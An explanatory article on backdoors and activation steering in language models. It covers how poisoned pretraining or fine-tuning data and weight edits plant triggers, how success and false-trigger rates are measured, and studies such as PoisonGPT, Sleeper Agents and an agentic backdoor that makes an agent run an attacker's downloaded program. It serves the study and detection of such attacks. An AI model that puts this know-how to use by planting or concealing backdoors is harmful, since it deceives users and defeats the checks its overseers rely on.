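# Backdoors and activation steering: how changes to a model's weights and activations persist, and what access they require

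## Weights, activations and attacks that alter them

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts how it continues. Its behaviour comes from billions of stored numbers, called weights, which a fixed procedure combines with the input text. In many attacks, the attacker writes an input that leads the model to do something its developer tried to prevent. Other attacks alter the model itself. A backdoor is hidden behaviour stored in the weights and triggered by a particular cue in the input. Activation steering shifts the intermediate values, called activations, that the model computes while processing an input, without changing the weights. The two alterations differ in how long they last and what access they require, and both differences follow from how a model computes.

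Someone may want a model that normally answers English questions in English to answer in French. They can ask for French in the prompt, train the model further until it answers in French by default, or push its activations towards French while it computes the reply. All three methods may produce the same reply, word for word, but they differ in how they affect someone who uses the model next week.

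### From text to the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each input token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. This row is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, which the model combines with information about the token's position in the text.

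This vector then passes through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. A layer has two parts, and the first of them, attention, brings in information from other positions. Multiplying the stream vector by three grids of weights produces a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors. The model compares the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*:

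score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The model multiplies each value by its share, sums the results and uses another grid of weights to convert the sum back to the length of the stream. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention can carry information about the chicken to the position of "it". Real models run many such comparisons in parallel in every layer.

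The second part of the layer, the feedforward network, treats each position separately and has weights of its own. It reads the stream after attention has added to it. The whole layer therefore amounts to an addition:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feedforward output

The name "residual stream" and much of the thinking around it come from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a channel that all the layers use to communicate and that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. They also point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This makes steering possible, because a vector added from outside at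 one layer passes to later layers just as the model's own results do.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more grid of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the program picks either the most probable token or a random one from among the likelier ones. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The model answers in French when French tokens get high scores, so a person who wants French has to change the text, the weights or the stream, which determine the scores, or override the scores directly.

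Activations are the values a model computes as it processes an input, including the stream vectors, queries, keys and attention outputs. They depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every question. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two models that anyone can download. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers, and its residual stream is 2,880 numbers wide at each token position.

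The program discards most activations once the model has chosen the next token. It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache, because attention needs them for every new token and recomputing them each time would be wasteful. In gpt-oss-120b, each of the 36 layers produces eight keys and eight values of 64 numbers each, for a total of 36,864 numbers per token. The cache grows as a conversation goes on and may be kept from one reply to the next, but it is specific to one text. Unlike the weights, it can be rebuilt from the transcript if the program deletes it, though this takes some computing time.

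### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights, in stages, and each stage starts from the numbers that the one before it left behind.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in enormous amounts of text. The error at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the average error, then moves it slightly that way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run this process for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens and put the training run at 2.1 million hours of chip time. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently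 but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. If all the answers were in French, training would shift the weights until the model was likely to reply in French.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The reward may be based on human preferences or, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics, on an automatic check. A developer could also use this method to get the model to reply in French, by rewarding French replies. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up post-training. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want.

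A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some moment in this process. It is an ordinary file or set of files. The checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b takes up 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Developers load a checkpoint to begin the next stage of training, to test the model or to put it into service, and a company that publishes an "open-weight" model publishes a checkpoint. Some changes to the weights can be stored without making a new copy of the whole file. In a method called LoRA, the person training the model freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, and the program adds their contribution to that of the originals. Jurafsky and Martin note that users can swap these extra sets in and out. A French-speaking model could consist of an untouched checkpoint and a small companion file. The companion file is as durable as any other stored file, but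 it affects only those who load it.

### What outlasts a conversation

A model uses its weights to answer a question but does not change them. It can still appear to learn during a conversation. If a user explains an invented card game in one message, the model can play it in the next, because the explanation is still in the text it processes. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this learning from context involves no gradient-based update to the parameters. A new conversation starts from the same weights. Products that seem to remember a user across conversations can do so by saving notes as text and feeding them back to the model.

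User conversations can change a model's weights if the model is later trained on them. Developers often continue fine-tuning a model after release, and the reference system in *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, allows for continuous learning from users' inputs. The conversations only supply training data, and a separate training step produces the new weights.

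In the first case of the French example, the request for French is in the prompt. If a user typed it, the next user still gets English. If the company behind a travel app wrote it into the instructions that precede every conversation, all users of that app get French, while another company's app built on the same model still answers in English. Anyone who can read the instructions can find the cause, and deleting one line removes it.

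Suppose someone changes a model's weights so that it opens every conversation in French, even when the prompt doesn't mention French, and saves the result. The behavior persists after a restart and appears in every copy of the file, on any machine. A company that serves the model over the internet can replace the file with a clean one. This is harder for a published checkpoint because other people already have copies, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access to its open models after release.

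A weight change can also be conditional, affecting the model's output only when the input contains a trigger. A user who never supplies the trigger notices nothing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies one such model, the eight-billion-parameter Gaperon-8B. During pretraining, its makers planted a harmless trigger that switches the output from English to French.

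In the remaining case, the person who runs the model steers it by having the program add a "French" direction to the residual stream each time the model computes a token. Users again get French replies that nothing in the prompt explains, and from the replies alone they could hardly tell whether the operator had steered the model or changed its weights. But the checkpoint on the disk is unchanged, so somebody who copies it to another machine gets a model that answers in English. The original operator also gets English answers after switching off the extra step.

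Turning off steering toward French halfway through a conversation may not restore English at once. The French replies remain in the model's input, and the cached keys and values from layers above the point of steering still reflect the steering. A new conversation starts without either. If steering seems permanent to the users of a service, it is because a persistent instruction in the service's software reapplies it on every run.

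### Attacks on the input and attacks on the model

The same division separates two classes of attack. In a prompt-based attack, the attacker only supplies input, such as a message to the model or text hidden in a web page or document that the model will read on somebody's behalf. In a model-exploiting attack, the attacker alters the model. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for attacks on a model's architecture, training process or inference mechanism, including backdoors and activation steering. It also includes a technique that forces the program to pick less likely tokens at the final step, which exposes answers the model would otherwise have withheld. That technique changes neither weights nor activations directly. For questions about persistence, it is more useful to limit the term to attacks that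 alter weights or activations.

AISI Japan classifies attacks by the part of the system they target. Prompt injection falls under input, while poisoned training data and tampered training programs fall under training. A third category, the model, covers the weights, the files that hold them and the memory in which the model runs. The training and model categories are both relevant here because an attacker can change the weights through training or by altering the finished file directly.

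What an attacker can do to a model depends on their access to it. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs, but nothing more. Ordinary customers of commercial chatbots have this kind of access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so do most outside evaluators of AI models at present. White-box access is the ability to read or change a model's weights or activations. Typically the model's owner has it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has it for that copy. Changes to that copy don't affect the copies other people run, so an attacker would have to get those people to use the altered version.

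Many authors add a grey-box level between white-box and black-box access, but they disagree on what it includes. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the logs, prompts and configuration of a deployed system but not the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it includes a limited view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model on one's own data. Both documents concern investigators and evaluators who are given access, but the disagreement also matters for attackers, because a customer who uploads examples to a company's fine-tuning service changes the resulting model's weights without necessarily seeing them.

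In the French example, writing the prompt requires only black-box access. Steering requires white-box access to the running model, because the vector has to be added to the stream in the middle of the computation. The access needed to change the weights varies. The owner of the checkpoint can change them directly, and so can an intruder who is able to overwrite the file. Someone with no access to the model may also change them by getting enough French answers into its training data.

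## What counts as a backdoor

A language model has a backdoor if it shows a target behaviour that somebody chose in advance when the input contains a trigger, behaves normally on other inputs, and holds the link between the trigger and the behaviour in its weights. Gaperon-8B has a backdoor by this definition, although its makers meant no harm when they planted a trigger that makes it switch from English to French.

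*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small example, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities and to correct users who suggest a wrong answer. In some training examples, a short phrase precedes the question and the answer agrees with the user, whether or not the user is right. After training, the model tells a user who guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito that it is Lima, but confirms Quito if the phrase is present.

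An instruction in the prompt could produce the same exchange. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) classifies some attacks as backdoors even though they use only the model's input. Under the storage condition, these are prompt-based attacks, because deleting the instruction ends them. It doesn't matter how the link got into the weights. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies one definition to models trained on poisoned examples and to models whose weights the attacker edited directly.

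A trigger can be a word, a writing style, a sentence structure or a topic. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions attacks that spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation. It also cites work in which fine-tuning the model sets off the hidden behaviour. The definition used here excludes that case, because fine-tuning changes the weights rather than the input.

### From road signs to language models

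*You Are the Trigger* traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a trojan in a neural network. Most later papers start from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which is about images. It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one, and checks only its accuracy on test images. The first experiments used handwritten digits, with bright pixels in a corner as the trigger. When the attack was meant to make the network misread one particular digit as another, it succeeded on at least 99.9% of images with the trigger. The network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network.

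They then trained a road-sign detector that labelled 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. But training with one of the stickers reduced accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) extended the idea to pretrained language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They worked with BERT, a model that companies commonly downloaded and fine-tuned for jobs such as filtering spam. Their attacker altered the weights before the victim fine-tuned them, so the victim could train on clean data and still end up with a backdoor. In a test on film reviews, the trigger made the model classify every negative review as positive when the attacker knew the victim's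 data. The backdoored models' accuracy on ordinary reviews was 91.5% to 93.1%, against 92.9% for a clean model. When the attacker used a different set of reviews, the simplest method flipped only 14.5% of negative reviews in one test.

An attacker can make a model that writes text do more than give a wrong label. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found 65 papers on poisoning attacks. Some of these attacks give summaries a political slant or make a model answer as if it had received a hidden instruction.

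### Measuring a backdoor

Two rates describe how reliably a trigger controls the model:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour / all triggered inputs tested

false triggering rate = untriggered inputs that produce the target behaviour / all untriggered inputs tested

Suppose testers send English prompts to a model with a French backdoor and to an unaltered copy. The counts below are invented.

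| Test prompts | Number of prompts | French replies, backdoored model | French replies, unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 200 | 190 | 2 |
| Ordinary prompts | 1,000 | 4 | 3 |
| With part of the trigger | 200 | 50 | 2 |

The attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%. The false triggering rate is 0.4% on ordinary prompts but 25% on prompts that contain part of the trigger, so a false triggering rate means little unless the testers report which prompts they used.

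The last column matters because an unaltered model sometimes shows the target behaviour too. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) recommend subtracting the unaltered model's rate from the backdoored model's, here 95 minus 1, or 94 percentage points. They examined attacks that use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger and concluded that the backdoor was not the main reason for the high success rates. Rewriting a sentence in an unusual style can also cause a classifier without a backdoor to misclassify it.

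Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* that text resembling a trigger can also set off a backdoor. Their trigger was a long, everyday sentence about going to see a film. The backdoored classifier lost only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on clean reviews and gave the attacker's answer on 96% of reviews containing the full sentence. Three shorter sentences made from parts of the trigger produced that answer on 94%, 93% and 40% of reviews, compared with 6% to 7% for a clean model. People write such sentences in real reviews, so ordinary users would have set off this backdoor by accident and might have exposed it.

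*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoored models that use software tools, reports an attack success rate above 94% in every configuration. With the triggers in its main experiments, the backdoors activated falsely on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general queries. Those queries are an easier test than Yang's near misses, so the low rate doesn't show that the newer backdoors are more precise.

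For target behaviours that are a matter of degree, such as hostility in a summary, Fendley and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with an average of scores between 0 and 1. They also measure persistence by recalculating the attack success rate after someone has fine-tuned the model or applied a defence.

### Why a good benchmark score is weak evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary inputs, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to work, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three tokens.

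The attacker also has a reason to keep the score high. In the scenario Gu and colleagues considered, the customer rejects any network below an agreed accuracy. The backdoored models in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* lost less than 1% of their score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. If clean and backdoored models are about equally likely to pass, a pass is little evidence that a model is clean. A poor score is a reason not to use a model, but it can have many causes besides a backdoor. Researchers therefore also examine weights and activations to detect backdoors.

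### Attacks and faults that resemble backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around restrictions on a model's output. It exploits weaknesses the model already has, whereas a trigger depends on a change somebody made to the model earlier. If a clean copy of the model exists, sending it the same input helps to tell the two apart. A jailbreak should still work on the clean copy, while a trigger should have no special effect.

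Adversarial examples are inputs modified, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. Gu and colleagues call them bugs in non-malicious models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds that anyone may be able to exploit such a bug, while its backdoor requires a secret key that the malicious trainer holds. The backdoor also needs a much smaller change to the input. For an input of *d* numbers, the change is on the order of *d*^ε for some small ε, compared with √*d* for naturally occurring adversarial examples. If *d* is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, these are about 2.5 and 100.

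Poisoned training data does not always create a backdoor. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance. In one early case, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained many words from legitimate emails, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Availability poisoning has no trigger and usually shows up in standard accuracy tests.

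A downloaded model may also come with malicious code, because some file formats can hold instructions that a computer runs when it loads the model. AI-Radar's *Critical Alert* reports on an upload to Hugging Face, a site where people share models, that posed as a privacy filter and distributed malware. Such code attacks the computer and can do so before anyone has prompted the model. A backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers among the weights, so a file that contains no code can hold one, and a malware scanner has nothing to find. NIST also describes architectural backdoors, in which the attacker changes the model's structure so that it responds to a trigger. If the behaviour disappears when someone loads the same weights into an unaltered version of the program, it does not meet the storage condition.

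Some accidental flaws closely resemble backdoors. They are in the weights and depend on a cue, but nobody chose the resulting behaviour as a target. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an image classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with its training data. It also cites a classifier that tends to label an image "deer" when someone adds antlers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar weaknesses in other models trained without tampering, including a language model.

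Khaddaj and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the training data or the attack, no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature of the data. Evidence of intent may have to come from outside the model, such as from records of who trained it and on what. The distinction still matters for repairs. *EX-RAY* (2021), a study of image classifiers, found that planted backdoors were easier to mitigate than natural ones. A natural backdoor can be a sign that some feature is too common in the training data.

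### Hard cases

In 2023 two employees of Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, explains that they used a technique for editing single facts in a model's weights. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not disclose that it was rigged to spread disinformation.

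PoisonGPT stores a chosen target behaviour in its weights. Its trigger is the subject of the question, which an innocent user supplies without the attacker's help. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the input unmodified, and on that reading PoisonGPT counts as a backdoor. It is a narrow one, because a question about the moon landing gives no control over answers on other subjects, whereas Kurita's attacker could flip the result for any negative review by adding a keyword. There is also little evidence that the model behaves normally elsewhere. Huynh and Hardouin report a 0.1% difference in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, which would hardly reveal damage to other historical facts. Mithril was also developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in the demonstration.

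A model has no clock, but many services put the current date in the prompt, and the 2024 Sleeper Agents study used the year given there as a trigger. This still counts as a backdoor, because the definition doesn't require the attacker to supply the trigger. NIST's glossary, however, requires a trigger to be rare in normal operation, and a future date that is absent while the developer tests the model may later appear in every conversation. Users of the service would then see only the target behaviour, and somebody might notice quickly. With a date trigger, the attacker doesn't need to reach the model again but can't control who sees the result.

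A hidden behaviour can be a backdoor even if the developer planted it, as the dishonest trainer does in *BadNets*. The test is whether the people who rely on the model know about the behaviour. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, which is also conditional behaviour in the weights, but it doesn't usually count as a backdoor because they usually announce it.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filters, and it sometimes refused after planning a full answer in its reasoning. If DeepSeek trained this refusal on purpose and kept it secret, it was a backdoor, though an unreliable one. CrowdStrike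 could not establish what DeepSeek had intended.

The same tests found a flaw that probably nobody intended. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, and ran each combination five times. The code was vulnerable 19% of the time without any added description, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its errors could account for part of the difference if the political wording affected the grades.

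CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political values may have given certain names negative associations, which affected unrelated work. If so, this was an accidental flaw and not a backdoor. The cue raised the rate of insecure code by only 8.2 percentage points, far less than the planted triggers described above, which fits that explanation. But someone could have planted a backdoor that works only some of the time, so the weak effect does not rule out sabotage.

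## How a backdoor gets in through the training pipeline

An attacker can plant a backdoor at any stage of a model's training, or in the saved file afterwards. Developers collect pretraining text from the open web, so an attacker needs very little access to poison it, but can't see or steer the training that follows. An attacker who instead supplies a finished checkpoint controls every weight in it but has to get other people to use it.

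### Text gathered for pretraining

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post on a forum, so an attacker can add to a model's pretraining text without breaking into any system. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies later used as training data.

The attacker has to get documents into the corpus, the text the developer trains the model on. They don't need to know the model's design, how it divides text into tokens, or how the developer will turn the base model into an assistant. In Zhang's experiments, the attacker also had no control over the order in which the documents appeared in training.

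Pretraining a large model is expensive, so earlier research on poisoning focused on later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison from pretraining would still affect a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

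The researchers tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger, which made the model produce gibberish in one attack, repeat the text of its prompt in another, and comply with harmful requests in the third. Repeating the prompt can expose confidential instructions. The fourth made the model favor a certain product or state a certain falsehood for all users. It had no trigger, so it was data poisoning without a backdoor.

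Every attack except the one on harmful requests persisted through post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it persisted even when the attacker wrote only 0.001% of the corpus. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. But Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, so a persistent attack did not necessarily work reliably.

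### A percentage or a fixed number of documents

A tenth of a percent of a 100-billion-token corpus is 100 million tokens, as much text as a thousand novels of 100,000 tokens each. In a trillion-token corpus, it is a billion tokens. Larger models usually train on more text, so if a backdoor needed a fixed percentage of poisoned text, larger models would be harder to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They trained 72 models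 in total, including repeats and extra runs that gave the two smallest models half or double the usual amount of text.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability a model assigns to the average token, so random text scores high. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

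The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, about the length of four novels. The table compares that fixed amount with a fixed percentage. The last row shows how the two measures diverge on a corpus larger than any used for training in either study.

| Size of corpus | 0.1% of the corpus | 250 documents as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million tokens | 0.0035% |
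| 100 billion tokens | 100 million tokens | 0.00042% |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 0.0000042% |

To poison 0.1% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data, an attacker would have had to write about 620 times as much text as Souly's attacker did. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution by extra clean text.

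The researchers checked the result with a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway checkpoint. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

Both target behaviours are simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiments with 250 documents don't prove that so few poisoned documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, because the target behaviour was gibberish output and the largest model tested was far smaller than those now in use. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor in pretrained models, before any post-training.

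### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more damaging target behaviour in agents that write commands for a computer to execute. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, changing what the backdoor did without modifying the model again.

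The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which the attacker wrote at most 0.1%. Training after that was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check. The attacker knew nothing about these later stages or about the software around the finished agent.

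Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text already found on the intended victim's computers. The attacker doesn't have to deliver an ordinary trigger once the model is in use, because the victim's own request sets off the backdoor.

The results below are averages over three training runs, measured after the last stage of post-training, with 0.1% poison.

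| Weights | Trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Hu and colleagues' headline figure, the 92.7% in the bottom row, is the share of about 1,000 prompts for which at least one of the model's 32 answers contained the attacker's command. In a single attempt, the 4-billion-weight model issued the command 50.9% of the time, ranging from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs.

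They justify the count of 32 by noting that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, with many users, and that the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning fits an attacker who wants to get into any one of a company's machines. For a person who gives the agent a single task, the rate per attempt better measures the risk.

Repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if all prompts were equally vulnerable. In one run with the rare string, the largest model issued the command in 4.0% of attempts. At that rate on every prompt, 32 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once on 73% of prompts (1 − 0.96³²). The actual figure was 20%, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts.

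Hu and colleagues also tested the two triggers in different kinds of request. They tested the rare string in routine tasks, such as managing files, and excluded requests to download or install anything. They tested the ordinary trigger in requests to set up software, where downloading a program is a natural step. Some of the difference between 10.5% and 92.7% may therefore come from the tasks. Models trained without poison never issued the attacker's command in either test.

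Testing immediately after pretraining would have understated how effective the backdoor became. The 4-billion-weight model with the ordinary trigger then had a 32-attempt success rate that averaged 30.2% across three runs, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the format of a conversation, and was 91.3% after DPO.

Standard tests did not reveal the backdoors either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. When Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-string prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. They report no matching control for the ordinary trigger, so it is less clear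 how often that backdoor would activate on requests that only resemble triggered ones.

#### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison, using the rare string and the 4-billion-weight model. These were single runs, so chance had more influence on the results. The 32-attempt success rate fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%. With 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. At that lowest level, 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so the backdoor was still there, but an attacker could hardly have relied on it.

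Hu's team also tried 250 documents, the number that had been enough in Souly's experiments. The success rate was zero in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. However, Hu's documents were much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens each (2,500 of them made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens). 250 of them therefore contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly's 250.

The four runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are closer to Souly's in the amount of poisoned text. None had a success rate above 1.4% after post-training. An amount of poison that reliably made Souly's models produce gibberish therefore rarely, if ever, made Hu's agents issue a command. The harder target behaviour probably explains part of the difference, but Hu's models had also gone through post-training and Souly's had not.

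#### How far the result extends

The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They acknowledge that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. They tested only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion weights, which is weak evidence for a prediction about models orders of magnitude larger.

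Results also varied widely between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate of the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. With the rare string, the same size of model averaged 4.0% at the full dose but reached 20.8% in a single run on a smaller corpus with a tenth as much poison. The rate also depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poison. A second design, based on earlier work, reached only 3.2% where the first reached 92.7%.

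In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. One attack, in which a backdoor planted in one language also works in others, had been reported as near-perfect on larger models. It failed completely on the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights.

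Hu and colleagues assumed that the poison would reach the corpus and added it to an existing dataset themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of it a developer's filters would have removed. They cite other work showing that such text can get through realistic collection systems, and argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of it because a small amount is enough to create a backdoor. Their low-dose results weaken that argument somewhat. At the largest size, a filter that removed 90% of the poison might have cut the rare-string backdoor from 20.0% to around 0.8%. They did not run the same series with the ordinary trigger, which matters most.

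Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which they train on a higher proportion of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how poison would fare in this stage. Their target behaviour was one fixed command, and they did not test whether poison could teach a model to adapt its command to the computer it was running on, or to write subtly flawed code tailored to each project.

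### Fine-tuning examples

Developers choose fine-tuning examples more carefully than pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks through fine-tuning data can be more powerful but are probably less practical, because companies often check this data by hand. The attacker must be able to add or change examples, which most people on the web cannot do. A contractor who writes examples for the developer could do this without seeing the model's weights, and so could someone who publishes a dataset that the developer later adopts.

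Some developers also produce fine-tuning examples automatically. They let a capable model browse websites and use software, record what it does, and train a cheaper model on the recordings. The owner of a website the capable model visits therefore has some influence over the fine-tuning data, even without contact with the developer.

Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The models still refused when the trigger was absent, even if the prompt contained a similar string.

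Some of these experiments also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The fine-tuned model is normally available only to the customer who uploaded the examples, so to reach other people, an attacker has to poison someone else's training data or offer them the model under another name.

A small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples let an attacker use a trigger phrase to manipulate a model's answers on a range of tasks. The experiment shows what an attacker could do with access to the data, but not how easily they could get that access. Souly and colleagues say there is less research on how attackers could poison fine-tuning data in practice than on how they could poison the web.

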